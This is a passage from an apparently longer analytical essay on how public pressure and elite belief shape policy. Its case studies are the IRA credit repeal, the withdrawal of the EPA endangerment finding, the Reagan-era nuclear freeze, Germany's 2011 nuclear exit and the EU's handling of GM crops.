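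Supporters of the IRA had hoped its investments would protect it. Most of the factory money companies announced after 2022 went to Republican-held districts. Eighteen House Republicans asked Speaker Mike Johnson in August 2024 not to repeal the credits hastily, and 21 signed a similar letter in March 2025. Yet none of the 21 voted against the House's budget bill that May, though it would have cut off wind and solar credits even faster than the final law did. In the Senate, Murkowski and two Republicans from Iowa, which gets most of its electricity from wind, helped secure the 12-month exception and remove a proposed tax on wind and solar projects.

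Local investment thus seems to have delayed the end of the wind and solar credits, but did not prevent it. It may have helped the factories more, since much of the manufacturing credit survived. Nuclear power and carbon storage had different advantages, because Republican leaders already liked nuclear power and oil companies had invested in carbon storage. Organised interests and party preferences therefore explain which credits survived at least as well as the location of investment does. Neither explanation requires Republicans to have become more worried about the climate.

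### The endangerment finding

Congress has never set a general limit on greenhouse gases. The EPA's authority to regulate them comes from the Clean Air Act, which requires it to regulate pollutants from new vehicles if, in its judgment, they contribute to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". In 2009 the EPA concluded that six greenhouse gases met this test, a decision known as the endangerment finding. The first greenhouse gas standards for cars followed in 2010. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program lists methane and power plant rules among the other rules that depended on the finding.

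The finding began with a lawsuit against an unwilling government. In 2003, George W. Bush's EPA refused to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles. *Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026) describes how the Supreme Court overruled it four years later in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. The Court held that the gases were air pollutants under the Act, and that the agency could decline to act only if it found they did not contribute to climate change or gave a reasonable explanation for not deciding whether they did. Bush still left office without making a finding, and Obama's EPA made it in December 2009. The Court changed the law without persuading the administration, but unwilling officials delayed its effect until voters had elected a new president.

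Trump's EPA proposed withdrawing the finding in August 2025. It argued partly that the science was too uncertain, relying on a report by five scientists whom the Department of Energy had chosen to challenge the mainstream view. A federal court ruled in January 2026 that the department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings and a fair balance of views.

In the final rule, issued in February 2026, the EPA dropped its argument about scientific uncertainty and relied on legal claims. It now reads the Clean Air Act as covering only pollution that causes local or regional damage. It also argues that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to matter on their own, that regulating them would be costly and futile, and that Congress would have given it clearer authority if it had wanted the agency to make such an important decision. Kranz and her co-authors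 point out that the Supreme Court rejected several of these arguments in 2007, and that the claim about small emissions is still partly scientific. The American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, says that the IRA amended the Act to give the EPA explicit authority over greenhouse gases.

The legal grounds affect how long the change lasts. If the EPA had relied only on scientific doubts, a later administration could have reviewed the evidence and restored the finding. If the courts agree that the agency has no authority, future presidents cannot regulate greenhouse gases under the Act unless Congress amends it, whatever they or the voters believe.

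The withdrawal has taken effect, ending all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Massachusetts and two dozen other states and territories, along with cities, health groups and environmental organisations, have challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington. The Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* records that many of the challengers asked the court in April to delay the main arguments while the EPA considered requests to reopen the rule. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), a blog post that supports the withdrawal, says they asked for another pause in July. *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026) reports that the case was still pending on 19 November.

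In September 2026 the EPA also revoked most of the Biden administration's limits on power plants. *Environmental and Public Health Groups Sue Over the Trump EPA’s Latest Attempt* (Gopal, 2026) reports another lawsuit. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, estimates that the repeal could add 7.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2047.

### Belief, attention or elections

This natural experiment is good evidence that a change of government can reverse policy without a change in national opinion. Even if public concern was perfectly level, the episode provides very little evidence about what a large rise in concern would do. Suppose that Democratic control raises the chance of a strong climate law by 50 percentage points, and that every ten-point rise in concern raises it by 20 points. If control changes hands while concern stays at 45%, an observer will see only the effect of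 the change in control.

The change of government altered decision-makers' incentives as well as their beliefs. Republicans answered to different voters and donors than Democrats did, and they wanted money for tax cuts, so a Republican who privately accepted climate science would still have had reasons to vote for the budget law.

Partisan voters are only part of the explanation. The politics and policy section of *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) found that 77% of registered voters supported regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant, including 56% of conservative Republicans. The question did not mention costs, which probably raised support. But if the figures are even roughly right, the EPA went further than many of the administration's own supporters said they wanted.

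It could do so at little risk. In the same survey, 59% of registered voters, and 76% of Republicans, said that a congressional candidate's position on renewable energy would not decide their vote. Only 10% of voters had contacted an official in the past year to urge action on global warming. Culpepper would expect business and officials to get their way under these conditions. The campaigners can attribute the reversal to the officials' disbelief, and Culpepper's theory can explain why nobody punished the officials for it.

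Voters had also chosen these officials. Democrats gained their 50th Senate seat when Jon Ossoff won a runoff in Georgia in January 2021 by about 55,000 votes. Without that seat, the IRA would probably not have passed. But neither the law nor its repeal was clearly a public verdict on climate change, because prices and immigration dominated the 2024 campaign and people vote for a party's whole programme.

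Better evidence would come from cases where these explanations predict different things. Republicans about to retire no longer need to fear primary voters. If they supported climate measures more often than similar colleagues seeking re-election, pressure rather than disbelief would be holding the others back. Researchers could also follow sceptical officials through a sudden rise in public attention to climate change, for instance after a disaster, to see whether they support climate measures while remaining unconvinced. To test the role of elections, researchers would need to know how many voters switched parties because of climate policy, which national polls on worry cannot establish.

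Referendums let people vote on climate policy separately from the rest of a party's programme. In November 2024, on the day Trump won the presidency, about 62% of voters in Washington state chose to keep a carbon-pricing law that their legislature had passed in 2021. That was about five points more than voted for Kamala Harris. Washington's voters had twice rejected ballot measures to introduce a carbon tax, so they were more willing to keep a carbon price that legislators had enacted than to create one themselves.

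## The nuclear freeze movement and the Reagan administration, 1980 to 1987

In the autumn of 1982, about a third of the American electorate could vote directly on whether the United States and the Soviet Union should both stop adding to their nuclear arsenals. Ronald Reagan's administration campaigned against the proposal, but it won in nine of the ten states that voted on it.

The defence researcher Randall Forsberg launched the idea of a nuclear freeze. According to the historian Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she spoke to peace groups that wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not, and told them that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both countries to stop. Her institute and three peace groups published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980. It proposed that both countries stop testing,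 producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Each side would be able to verify that the other had complied, and neither would have to give up weapons it already had. Forsberg thought the two arsenals were about equal, so a freeze would be fair and could lead to later cuts. Reagan replied that a freeze would remove the Soviet Union's reason to negotiate cuts.

In a 1981 Gallup poll cited in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (Cortright, 2022), 70% of Americans thought nuclear war was a real possibility. On 12 June 1982, between 750,000 and a million people demonstrated in New York, the largest political rally in US history up to then. In five polls from 1983, an average of 72% of Americans supported a freeze and 20% opposed it, almost the same as in 1982.

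Some of the support was shallow. In a Newsweek poll from March 1982, 60% favoured a freeze, although 43% had never heard of the campaign. California voters approved the freeze with only 52% of the vote. But the issue was much more salient than climate change was in 2009. In April 1982, Red Cavaney, a White House aide, expected it to crowd out almost every subject except jobs.

### What the administration believed

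Reagan appointed many people who thought that arms control had weakened the United States. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* counts 32 members of the Committee on the Present Danger, which had fought earlier arms agreements, in the administration by November 1981, including Reagan himself. Some officials talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war. Most did not deny that such a war would be terrible, but they thought American weakness made it more likely, while the freeze movement blamed the arms race.

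Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, quotes memos from the Reagan Library in which aides discuss how to defeat the movement or win over its supporters, not whether it might be right. Cavaney advised against ridiculing people who might hold their beliefs for moral reasons. James Cicconi, an assistant to the chief of staff, wanted the administration to "win the propaganda battle" by adopting the word "freeze". An unsigned memo recommended using the issue of abortion to divide the Catholic bishops, who had criticised the arms build-up.

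The White House also set up a group of officials from several departments, which *The SDI, a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement* identifies as the Nuclear Arms Control Information Policy Group. Robert McFarlane, who chaired it and later became national security adviser, told its members and their deputies to make at least four public appearances each within 30 days. He told Wittner that the administration had feared it would lose support in Congress for new weapons, and possibly lose the 1984 election. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped to start the freeze campaign, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union controlled it.

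### What policy did

The United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated a freeze. The United States kept developing new bombers and submarine missiles, and began deploying new missiles in Europe in November 1983. Other results ranged from changes in the policy agenda to changes in enforcement.

| Result | Grade |
|---|---|
| **Debates in Congress and the Democratic platform of 1984** | Agenda |
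| **House freeze resolution, 1983** | Symbolic response |
| **Reagan's softer language from 1982** | Symbolic response |
| **Offers to negotiate, 1981 and 1982** | Symbolic at first, since no agreement followed for years |
| **Limit on MX missiles** | Law |
| **Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 1987** | Law, then enforcement |

The House passed its freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149. The resolution was not binding and left the American and Soviet governments to decide when and how a freeze would begin. The Senate rejected a similar resolution. Within weeks of the House vote, Congress approved money for the MX, a new land-based missile with ten warheads, with support from many legislators who had backed the freeze.

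Congress was tougher on the MX at other times. In December 1982 it withheld production money, and Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, write that no modern president had previously lost a vote on a major weapons programme. The military eventually deployed 50 MX missiles. Cortright credits a parallel campaign with helping to cut the number from 200, but 200 was Jimmy Carter's figure, and Reagan had already reduced it to 100 in 1981. Some opponents of the MX also cared little about a freeze, including people in Utah and Nevada who did not want the missile near them. Even so, Congress placed a binding limit on an administration that wanted more missiles. This is weak evidence against the strong version of the campaigners' argument, because many of the legislators who voted for the limit may have been convinced that the missile was dangerous.

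The administration's language changed sooner than its weapons programmes. In April 1982, a month after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In May he proposed talks, known as START, on reducing long-range weapons. *The Second Cold War* treats this proposal as part of the administration's struggle to answer the movement. McFarlane explained that to get the money it needed from Congress, "you had to have an arms control policy worthy of the name". The first talks achieved very little.

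The administration could also use new language to pursue existing aims. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the administration reworked the established theory of "strategic stability" to justify its own policies at home and abroad. The theory concerns how to keep either side from gaining by striking first.

### An offer designed to fail

The 1987 treaty began as a proposal made for public relations. The Soviet Union was deploying SS-20 missiles that could reach Western Europe, and NATO planned to deploy American cruise and Pershing II missiles in response. Huge protests followed in Western Europe. On 18 November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the planned American missiles if the Soviet Union removed all of its own, a proposal known as the zero option.

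Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* collects officials' accounts of how the offer came about. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence and a committed opponent of arms control, devised it. His superior, Caspar Weinberger, hesitated because he feared the Soviet Union would accept. Thomas Graham, an arms control official, said the purpose was to make the negotiations fail so that deployment could go ahead. Other officials denied this, but they too linked the offer to the protests. One of them told a peace activist that the idea had come from her movement's banners.

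The plan worked at first. The Soviet Union refused the offer, the American missiles arrived, and Soviet negotiators walked out. But Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, wanted an agreement. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that a deal on these missiles wait for limits on Reagan's missile defence programme. George Shultz, the secretary of state, wrote that withdrawing the American offer at that point would have been "political dynamite". Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, had accepted the zero option because she hoped the Soviet Union would never agree to it. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in December, and by 1991 their countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

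Officials who did not want an agreement had therefore made an offer to quieten the public, and six years later they could not easily withdraw it. A symbolic offer can become binding if someone later accepts it. However, European protesters deserve more of the credit for the offer than the American freeze campaign, which was still mostly local in 1981. The treaty also differed from the freeze the campaign had asked for, which would have left the SS-20s in place. The treaty eliminated them but allowed both countries to keep building other nuclear weapons.

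### How the movement lost its force

Forsberg had planned to spend several years building local support before taking the issue into electoral politics, but members of Congress moved faster and introduced freeze resolutions in 1982. The campaign had little choice but to support the resolutions, even as amendments weakened them. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Maar thinks their candidate, Walter Mondale, failed to make arms control a defining issue.

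The political scientist David Meyer studied this process in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990). In the more recent *How to Save the World*, he argues that protest declines once institutions seem able to manage a problem, even if they have not solved it. Marching takes time and money, and moderates have less reason to march when Congress is debating their proposal and the president is offering talks. The coalition then loses the members who made it look mainstream. Meyer's account suggests that the falling demand in Wlezien and Soroka's thermostat model can also occur when policy only appears to change.

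In March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to develop a shield against nuclear missiles, which gave worried voters another reason to wait. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended such technology to him the previous summer, partly as an answer to the freeze campaign. Maar thinks SDI took over the movement's moral appeal, because it too offered an escape from the threat of nuclear war. News coverage of the movement fell sharply after 1983. Reagan campaigned as a peacemaker in 1984 and won 49 states.

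Meyer counts even the change in Reagan's language as a small gain that led to larger ones, so he does not regard absorption as simple defeat. But he also notes that a large protest movement preceded the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and that the number of tests then went up because governments held them underground.

### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. According to Overpeck's *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (2012), about 100 million people watched. White House staff had listed 26 possible responses. They decided not to dispute the film's picture of nuclear war, and argued instead that Reagan's policies were the best way to prevent one. Shultz made this case on ABC immediately after the film.

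Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening *The Day After* was broadcast, both before and after the film. It did not change views on armaments or nuclear war, or start a new wave of activism. The only unexpected result was a small rise in support for Reagan.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found larger effects by asking different questions. They surveyed people two weeks before the film and again afterwards. In the second survey, nuclear war was more salient to people, and they were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. But they also felt less able to make a difference, which could have discouraged them from following through.

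The findings are compatible because support for a freeze was already around 70%, so the film had more room to increase salience than agreement. The film's own contribution is harder to determine because many of the changes also appeared among people who had not seen it. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the surrounding publicity. American missiles also reached West Germany that week and Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks, which could also have made people think more about nuclear war.

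Reagan had watched the film in advance. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October, he wrote that it "left me greatly depressed", but concluded that the country needed a deterrent and had to prevent nuclear war. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 18 November, he dismissed the film as "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that his administration would use it to defend its existing policy. That day he also attended a briefing on plans for nuclear war, which he called "most sobering", and wrote that the Soviet Union feared an attack and needed reassurance. The film seems to have strengthened his dread of nuclear war without changing his view of how to prevent it.

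### Strength, protest or Gorbachev

In 1992 President George H. W. Bush said that the administration had ignored "the nuclear freeze crowd" and had succeeded through strength. The Soviet Union had more reason to give up its SS-20s once the United States had missiles in Europe to trade for them, but Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders denied that American military power had intimidated them. On long-range weapons, Shultz gave almost the opposite explanation from Bush's. He wanted an agreement partly because the political climate at home prevented the United States from keeping pace with Soviet land-based missiles.

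Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, used a statistical analysis and case studies to test the influence of protest across the Cold War. He found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek talks on strategic weapons, and he makes the same argument in his book *Domestic Society and International Cooperation*. This finding supports Wittner's account of 1982. But entering talks is only an early step, and an administration can negotiate without wanting an agreement, as the zero option showed.

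Wittner also credits the movement with influencing Gorbachev, who often met Western peace activists and followed their advice to separate the missile treaty from SDI. According to notes from a Politburo meeting, he described the move as a response to world opinion. He also had other motives, including the strain that the cost of the arms race put on a weak economy. If Wittner is right, Western protesters helped bring about the treaty partly by persuading a leader in Moscow, which fits the campaigners' emphasis on what elites believe.

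### Whether Reagan needed persuading

Paul Lettow and other historians think that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons all along. Some of the evidence predates the movement. In a speech to the 1976 Republican convention, Reagan warned that nuclear missiles could destroy civilisation within minutes. Yet he had opposed every arms control agreement that his predecessors negotiated. Maar objects that Lettow's explanation neglects domestic politics and overstates Reagan's role in nuclear policy, which he mostly left to advisers who detested arms control.

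The evidence of public pressure on Reagan is strongest for his first term. His campaign strategist, Richard Wirthlin, considered public fear of nuclear war "a huge vulnerability" in 1984. Meyer warns that officials rarely credit protesters for their decisions, which makes memoirs a poor guide to a movement's influence. Because such admissions are rare, those of Wirthlin and McFarlane deserve some weight.

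Political pressure explains Reagan's arms control policy less well in his second term than in his first. Congress still wanted negotiations in return for funding weapons, but Reagan could not run again and the movement was shrinking. Yet he discussed eliminating nuclear weapons with Gorbachev in 1986, and signed the 1987 treaty despite fierce opposition from conservatives in his own party. He would probably have done less if he had only been responding to pressure.

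Shultz recalled Reagan telling him in the autumn of 1983 that if arms control remained an issue and things got "hotter and hotter", he might propose to the Soviet leader that they abolish all nuclear weapons. Public pressure seems to have influenced when Reagan acted, but a president without his dislike of these weapons would hardly have suggested abolishing them. There is much less evidence that the freeze movement changed his mind, and he never accepted its case for a freeze.

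The treaty refutes the strong version of the campaigners' argument if Reagan acted only under pressure. It does not if he was already inclined towards disarmament, because the person with the final say then believed in the danger. If the protests convinced him, mobilising the public is one way to persuade the elite, and campaigners do not have to choose between the two.

Reagan also fits poorly with Segerie's view that presidents roughly average their advisers' opinions. In January 1986 Shultz told the State Department's arms control group that many of them opposed eliminating nuclear weapons but the president disagreed, and told them to start working out how to do it.

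## Two European decisions against expert and official opinion: nuclear power and modified crops

Reagan feared nuclear war before the freeze campaign began, so he is a poor test of whether voters can move a leader who doesn't believe in a risk. Two European decisions are better tests. In 2011 Germany's government decided to close all the country's nuclear reactors, less than a year after extending their operating lives. In the late 1990s the European Union stopped approving genetically modified (GM) crops, although its own scientific advisers thought the crops were safe.

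### Germany's reversal

Germany had decided to give up nuclear power once before. In 2000 a coalition of Social Democrats (SPD) and Greens agreed with the electricity companies that the reactors would close by the early 2020s. In the 2009 election Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats (CDU) promised to undo this, as the journalist Mark Hallam recalls in an opinion piece for the broadcaster DW. They won and formed a coalition with the pro-business Free Democrats (FDP). In October 2010 the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted by 308 to 289 to let the 17 reactors run for an average of 12 more years. Two-thirds of Germans opposed the extension in a poll from that autumn, cited by Rinscheid, Eberlein and colleagues (2019) in *Behavioral and Institutionalist Perspectives on Preference Formation*.

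On Friday 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling system at the Fukushima plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. On Sunday evening Merkel told the broadcaster ARD (2011) that German reactors were safe as far as anyone knew, and that her oath of office would oblige her to shut them at once if they were not. The interviewer said that 60,000 people had demonstrated against nuclear power the day before and asked whether she would lose voters. She answered that the government did not base its policy on every state election.

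The next day she suspended the extension for three months. By Tuesday the federal and state governments had agreed to take the seven oldest reactors offline for that period. Nobody had yet inspected a German reactor in light of the accident.

Two weeks later, on 27 March, Baden-Württemberg voted. The CDU had governed this rich southern state since 1953. Its share of the vote fell from 44.2% to 39.0%, while the Greens rose from 11.7% to 24.2% and took over the government with the SPD. The CDU won more votes than at the previous election, but turnout rose by almost 13 percentage points and most of the additional votes went to other parties. A dispute over a new railway station in Stuttgart also helped the Greens.

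Merkel had meanwhile asked two bodies for advice. The Reactor Safety Commission, a panel of engineers, reported in May that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power, though some older ones were vulnerable to a plane crash. An ethics commission, whose members included churchmen, academics and former politicians, recommended phasing out nuclear power within ten years. The environment ministry (BMU) paper *Developments in Germany following the nuclear disaster in Japan* reports that the ethics commission accepted that the risks might not have changed, but said that people's perception of them had.

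On 30 June the Bundestag voted 513 to 79 to close the reactors in stages by the end of 2022. Most of the opponents belonged to the Left party, which wanted a faster exit. The government later agreed to pay the electricity companies about €2.4 billion in compensation. The last three reactors closed on 15 April 2023, a few months late because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made gas scarce.

### Whether Merkel changed her mind

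Merkel's support for nuclear power before the accident seems to have been sincere. When she became environment minister in the 1990s, she said that people were demonising it. According to an essay in the magazine Blätter, she identified with the cause so strongly that it is hard to call her a lobbyist for the industry.

A month after the accident, Merkel said in a video podcast that she had always been in favour of nuclear power but now thought Germany had to manage without it sooner (Bundesregierung, *Video-Podcast der Bundeskanzlerin #15/11*, 2011). She explained why in a speech to the Bundestag on 9 June (Merkel, *Der Weg zur Energie der Zukunft*, 2011). She said she had accepted the remaining risk because she was convinced that a serious accident would not, in practice, happen in a technologically advanced country with high safety standards, and now one had. She added that everyone knew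 Germany would not have the same earthquake and tsunami, but she was worried because the probability estimates behind such decisions had turned out to be unreliable.

This argument is coherent and fits with her statement on 13 March that German reactors were safe on current knowledge. An engineer can correctly calculate a very low risk from wrong assumptions. If she meant what she said, an accident persuaded her, rather than campaigners.

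The timing makes her account harder to accept in full. She suspended the extension one day after defending the reactors' safety and 13 days before an election that her party was in danger of losing. DW's *Energy vs. Elections* (2011) reports on the minutes of a German industry federation meeting held on the day of the announcement. According to the minutes, the economy minister, Rainer Brüderle of the FDP, told business leaders that the coming elections had put politicians under pressure and that their decisions were therefore not always rational. Brüderle told parliament that the minutes were wrong, and the federation's chief executive agreed with him, though both men had an obvious reason to deny the remarks.

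Other CDU members have also pointed to the influence of voters. Norbert Lammert, then president of the Bundestag, called public opinion an important factor in the decision, according to Fortune's *Angela Merkel, once celebrated as one of the world's most popular politicians* (2024). He added that Merkel nearly always did what the majority expected of her. According to a review on Blog der Republik, the memoirs of Wolfgang Schäuble, then finance minister, also mention the electoral motive but leave unclear whether Merkel or her coalition partner Guido Westerwelle took the initiative.

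Her conduct after the pressure eased is better evidence than any of these recollections. She governed for ten more years without trying to reopen the question, and still defended the exit in the memoirs she published in 2024, three years after leaving office. A politician who had only wanted to get through a state election might have tried to undo it. But reversing the policy a second time would have been difficult, and politicians seldom disown their best-known decisions in their memoirs.

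Fear of losing votes most likely determined the speed of the moratorium, and Merkel most likely either already doubted her old position or soon came to believe her new one. Electoral fear and conviction can also reinforce each other, because politicians find it easier to accept an argument for what their voters want.

The beliefs of other legislators mattered as well as Merkel's. At most 214 of the 513 votes for the exit came from the SPD and the Greens, so about 300 came from the coalition that had passed the extension eight months earlier. Party discipline can explain many of those votes, and it is hard to believe that all 300 legislators changed their minds about reactor safety in the same spring. The later positions of some leaders suggest that they had not. Rinscheid and colleagues list Markus Söder, then Bavaria's environment minister, and Christian Lindner of the FDP among the prominent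 supporters of nuclear power who said after Fukushima that things had changed. In 2022 both wanted to keep the last reactors running. Energy prices had soared by then, however, so they may have judged the risk as they did after Fukushima but given more weight to the cost of closing the reactors.

### What refusing would have cost

Meyer and Schoen (2015), in *Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions*, used a series of online surveys to estimate how many votes the reversal saved. The surveys asked people to place themselves on a scale from −5 (shut every reactor immediately) to +5 (build more).

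| Average attitude | June–July 2010 | March 2011 | August–September 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supporters of the CDU and its Bavarian sister party** | 1.46 | −1.34 | −1.03 |
| **SPD supporters** | −1.95 | −3.06 | −2.71 |
| **Green supporters** | −3.10 | −3.88 | −3.52 |
| **No party** | −0.62 | −2.16 | −1.57 |
| **Everyone** | −1.02 | −2.24 | −2.08 |

The CDU's own supporters moved furthest. Meyer and Schoen calculated that between 9% and 14% of them would have left the party, mainly for the Greens and other parties of the left, if they had still seen it as it looked in 2010. The reversal won almost no new supporters. In May 2011, 72% of voters thought it was not credible, and only about 12% of opposition supporters found it credible, compared with 60% of the CDU's.

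The estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out the campaign that the opposition would have run against a government that had not reversed its policy. But the March survey began asking about nuclear power on the day Merkel announced the moratorium, and only 92 CDU supporters answered. Some of them may have been following her lead, in which case her reversal caused part of the change in opinion that appeared to have prompted it.

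A party leader can calculate this kind of loss without having any view on reactor safety. Suppose a party has 40% of the vote, a quarter of its voters disagree with it about nuclear power, and 4% of those would leave over it. The party loses 0.4 percentage points by ignoring them. Then an accident raises the share who disagree to a half, and the share of those who would leave to 20%. The party now loses 4 points by ignoring them. Disagreement has only doubled, but the loss is ten times as large because the issue has also become more salient. A leader willing to lose two points for a policy he or she thinks is right would keep it before the accident and drop it afterwards, without being persuaded that it was wrong.

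German opinion polls fit this pattern. Concern was already high in the autumn of 2010, when two-thirds of the public opposed the extension, but the government passed it anyway. Few of the people concerned were likely to vote for the CDU or to leave it over nuclear power. In Baden-Württemberg the Greens and the SPD finished three points ahead of the CDU and the FDP, so a loss of a few points was enough to decide who governed.

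### Why Germany and not Japan

The voters' threat was credible because they had another party to vote for. In 1975 farmers, students and winegrowers occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in Baden-Württemberg, and the state eventually abandoned the project. The protests spread, and the Green Party, which grew partly out of them, entered the Bundestag in 1983. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 turned the SPD against nuclear power too. *Understanding the German Nuclear Exit*, published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the Greens, dates the first nuclear protests to thirty years before the party joined the federal government in 1998. German elections are largely proportional, so a party with a tenth of the vote wins about a tenth of the seats. State elections take place almost every year, so voters rarely have to wait long to punish a party.

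Rinscheid and colleagues compared Germany with Japan and Canada by coding 1,956 statements about nuclear power from one leading newspaper in each country. They wanted to know which powerful people publicly abandoned their old positions, and whether others followed. They do not claim to know what anyone privately believed. Some politicians who follow may simply be copying those around them.

In Japan, the prime minister, Naoto Kan, did change his position. He said that the Fukushima accident had made him realise the scale of the risks and that Japan should aim to do without nuclear power. But among the ten people best connected in the debate, he was the only one to say that the accident had changed the conditions for nuclear power. He resigned in August 2011. His successor let two reactors restart in 2012 and put off a plan for a gradual exit after the country's largest business associations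 lobbied against it. That December, candidates who promised an exit failed to win over voters, and the pro-nuclear Liberal Democratic Party won in a landslide (Kim, 2017).

Japan's prime minister was convinced that the country should give up nuclear power after its own disaster, but he could not bring about an exit. Before 2011 Japan had only a weak anti-nuclear movement and no equivalent of the Greens. Its experience suggests that convincing the head of government is not enough. It also makes it doubtful that the evidence alone persuaded German politicians, because Japanese politicians had more of it and mostly drew a different conclusion.

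Japan's electricity supply, however, changed more than its policy. New safety rules, lawsuits and the need for local consent kept most reactors idle, and by the end of 2025 only 14 of the 54 that existed before the accident had restarted. Canada is a clearer case of policy changing little. Its regulator tightened safety standards, but support for nuclear power stayed stable in Ontario, where most of the industry is, and governments did not face an angry majority.

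In 2016, Switzerland held a referendum on whether to leave nuclear power faster. Two surveys in mid-October found 57% and 61% in favour, but six weeks later only 45.8% voted for it. The vote came five years after the Fukushima accident and followed a campaign in which energy companies and their political allies opposed the measure.

### How Europe stopped approving modified crops

The EU approved its first GM crops in the mid-1990s, and the first shipments of American GM soya arrived in the autumn of 1996. Earlier that year, in March, British ministers had admitted that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably caused a fatal brain disease in humans, after spending years assuring people that beef from herds with BSE was safe to eat. BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification, but the admission gave Europeans reason to doubt official assurances about food.

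Supermarkets gave way to public concern before most governments did. In 1998 Iceland, a British chain of frozen-food shops, removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products, and by the end of 1999 its main competitors had done the same. Some of them had been selling a clearly labelled GM tomato purée since 1996, and it had sold well. None of them had found the ingredients to be dangerous. A shop could switch to conventional ingredients at a modest cost, and risked losing customers to competitors if it refused. Once the supermarkets had dropped GM ingredients, food manufacturers had less reason to lobby for new approvals and farmers had less reason to plant GM crops.

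Britain's prime minister, Tony Blair, was openly unconvinced by critics of GM crops, and in early 1999 he said he was happy to eat GM food. His government nevertheless agreed with the industry to delay commercial planting while researchers studied the effects on wildlife. In 2004 it approved one type of GM maize, with conditions, and the manufacturer then abandoned it. No British farmer has grown a GM crop commercially.

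At EU level, a few governments were enough to stall the approval of modified crops. Approving a crop required 62 of the member states' 87 votes, which were allocated roughly by size, so 26 votes could prevent a majority. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, which had 30 votes, declared that they would hold up new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. The European Commission could still have approved crops itself when ministers failed to decide, but it did not, and the EU authorised no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004.

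The Commission's scientific committees had given favourable opinions on crops that were waiting for approval or that individual countries had banned. Later research supported those opinions. In 2010 the Commission summarised 25 years of EU-funded work by more than 500 research groups and concluded that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones.

The five governments' beliefs are less clear. France had sponsored an application for a GM maize that the EU approved in early 1997. Weeks later the French prime minister banned farmers from growing it but allowed its import, and the head of the country's expert committee on genetic engineering resigned in protest. The government is unlikely to have thought the maize was dangerous to eat, since it allowed imports. It might have worried about the effects on the environment, but its own experts had addressed those.

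The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, and in 2006 a panel ruled that the EU had unduly delayed approvals of GM crops. It also found that bans in six countries were not based on proper risk assessments. The panel did not rule on whether GM crops were safe. Approvals for import had resumed by then, but the ruling led to little additional planting in Europe. When the Commission tried to make countries lift their bans, other governments repeatedly voted down its proposals.

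A 2015 law settled the conflict by letting governments ban the cultivation of modified crops for reasons other than safety, such as land use, farm policy or public order. By October of that year, 17 countries and four regions had used it. The law gave ministers an official way to grant voters a ban without sharing their safety concerns or disputing the scientific advice.

The blockade is therefore better evidence than the German exit against the strong version of the campaigners' argument. Blair and the Commission are on record as unconvinced, and both allowed a restriction that they had the power to resist. The evidence is weaker for the five governments, because some of their ministers were probably sincere in their concern. A defender of the strong version could say that convincing those ministers was what mattered, but that would reduce the requirement from persuading the policy elite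 to persuading a well-placed minority of it.

The restrictions also have a large gap. Europe imports around 30 million tonnes of soya a year for animal feed, most of it genetically modified, and shops do not have to label the meat, milk and eggs from animals that eat it. Livestock farmers depend on these imports and few shoppers know about them. Culpepper would expect an industry to keep what it needs under those conditions.

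### The loosening of 2026

Breeders can now change a plant's own genes precisely, without adding any from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that these gene-edited plants fell under the existing rules for GM crops. The Commission proposed relaxing those rules in 2023, and the European Parliament gave its final approval on 17 June 2026 (Council of the EU, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026).

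Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, describe two categories of plants. Plants in the first have changes that conventional breeding could have produced, and once authorities confirm this, they will treat the plants much like ordinary ones. Plants with more complex changes stay under the GM rules, and ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* notes that countries can still ban their cultivation. At Parliament's request, plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot enter the first category. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the regulation came into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it will not apply until two years later.

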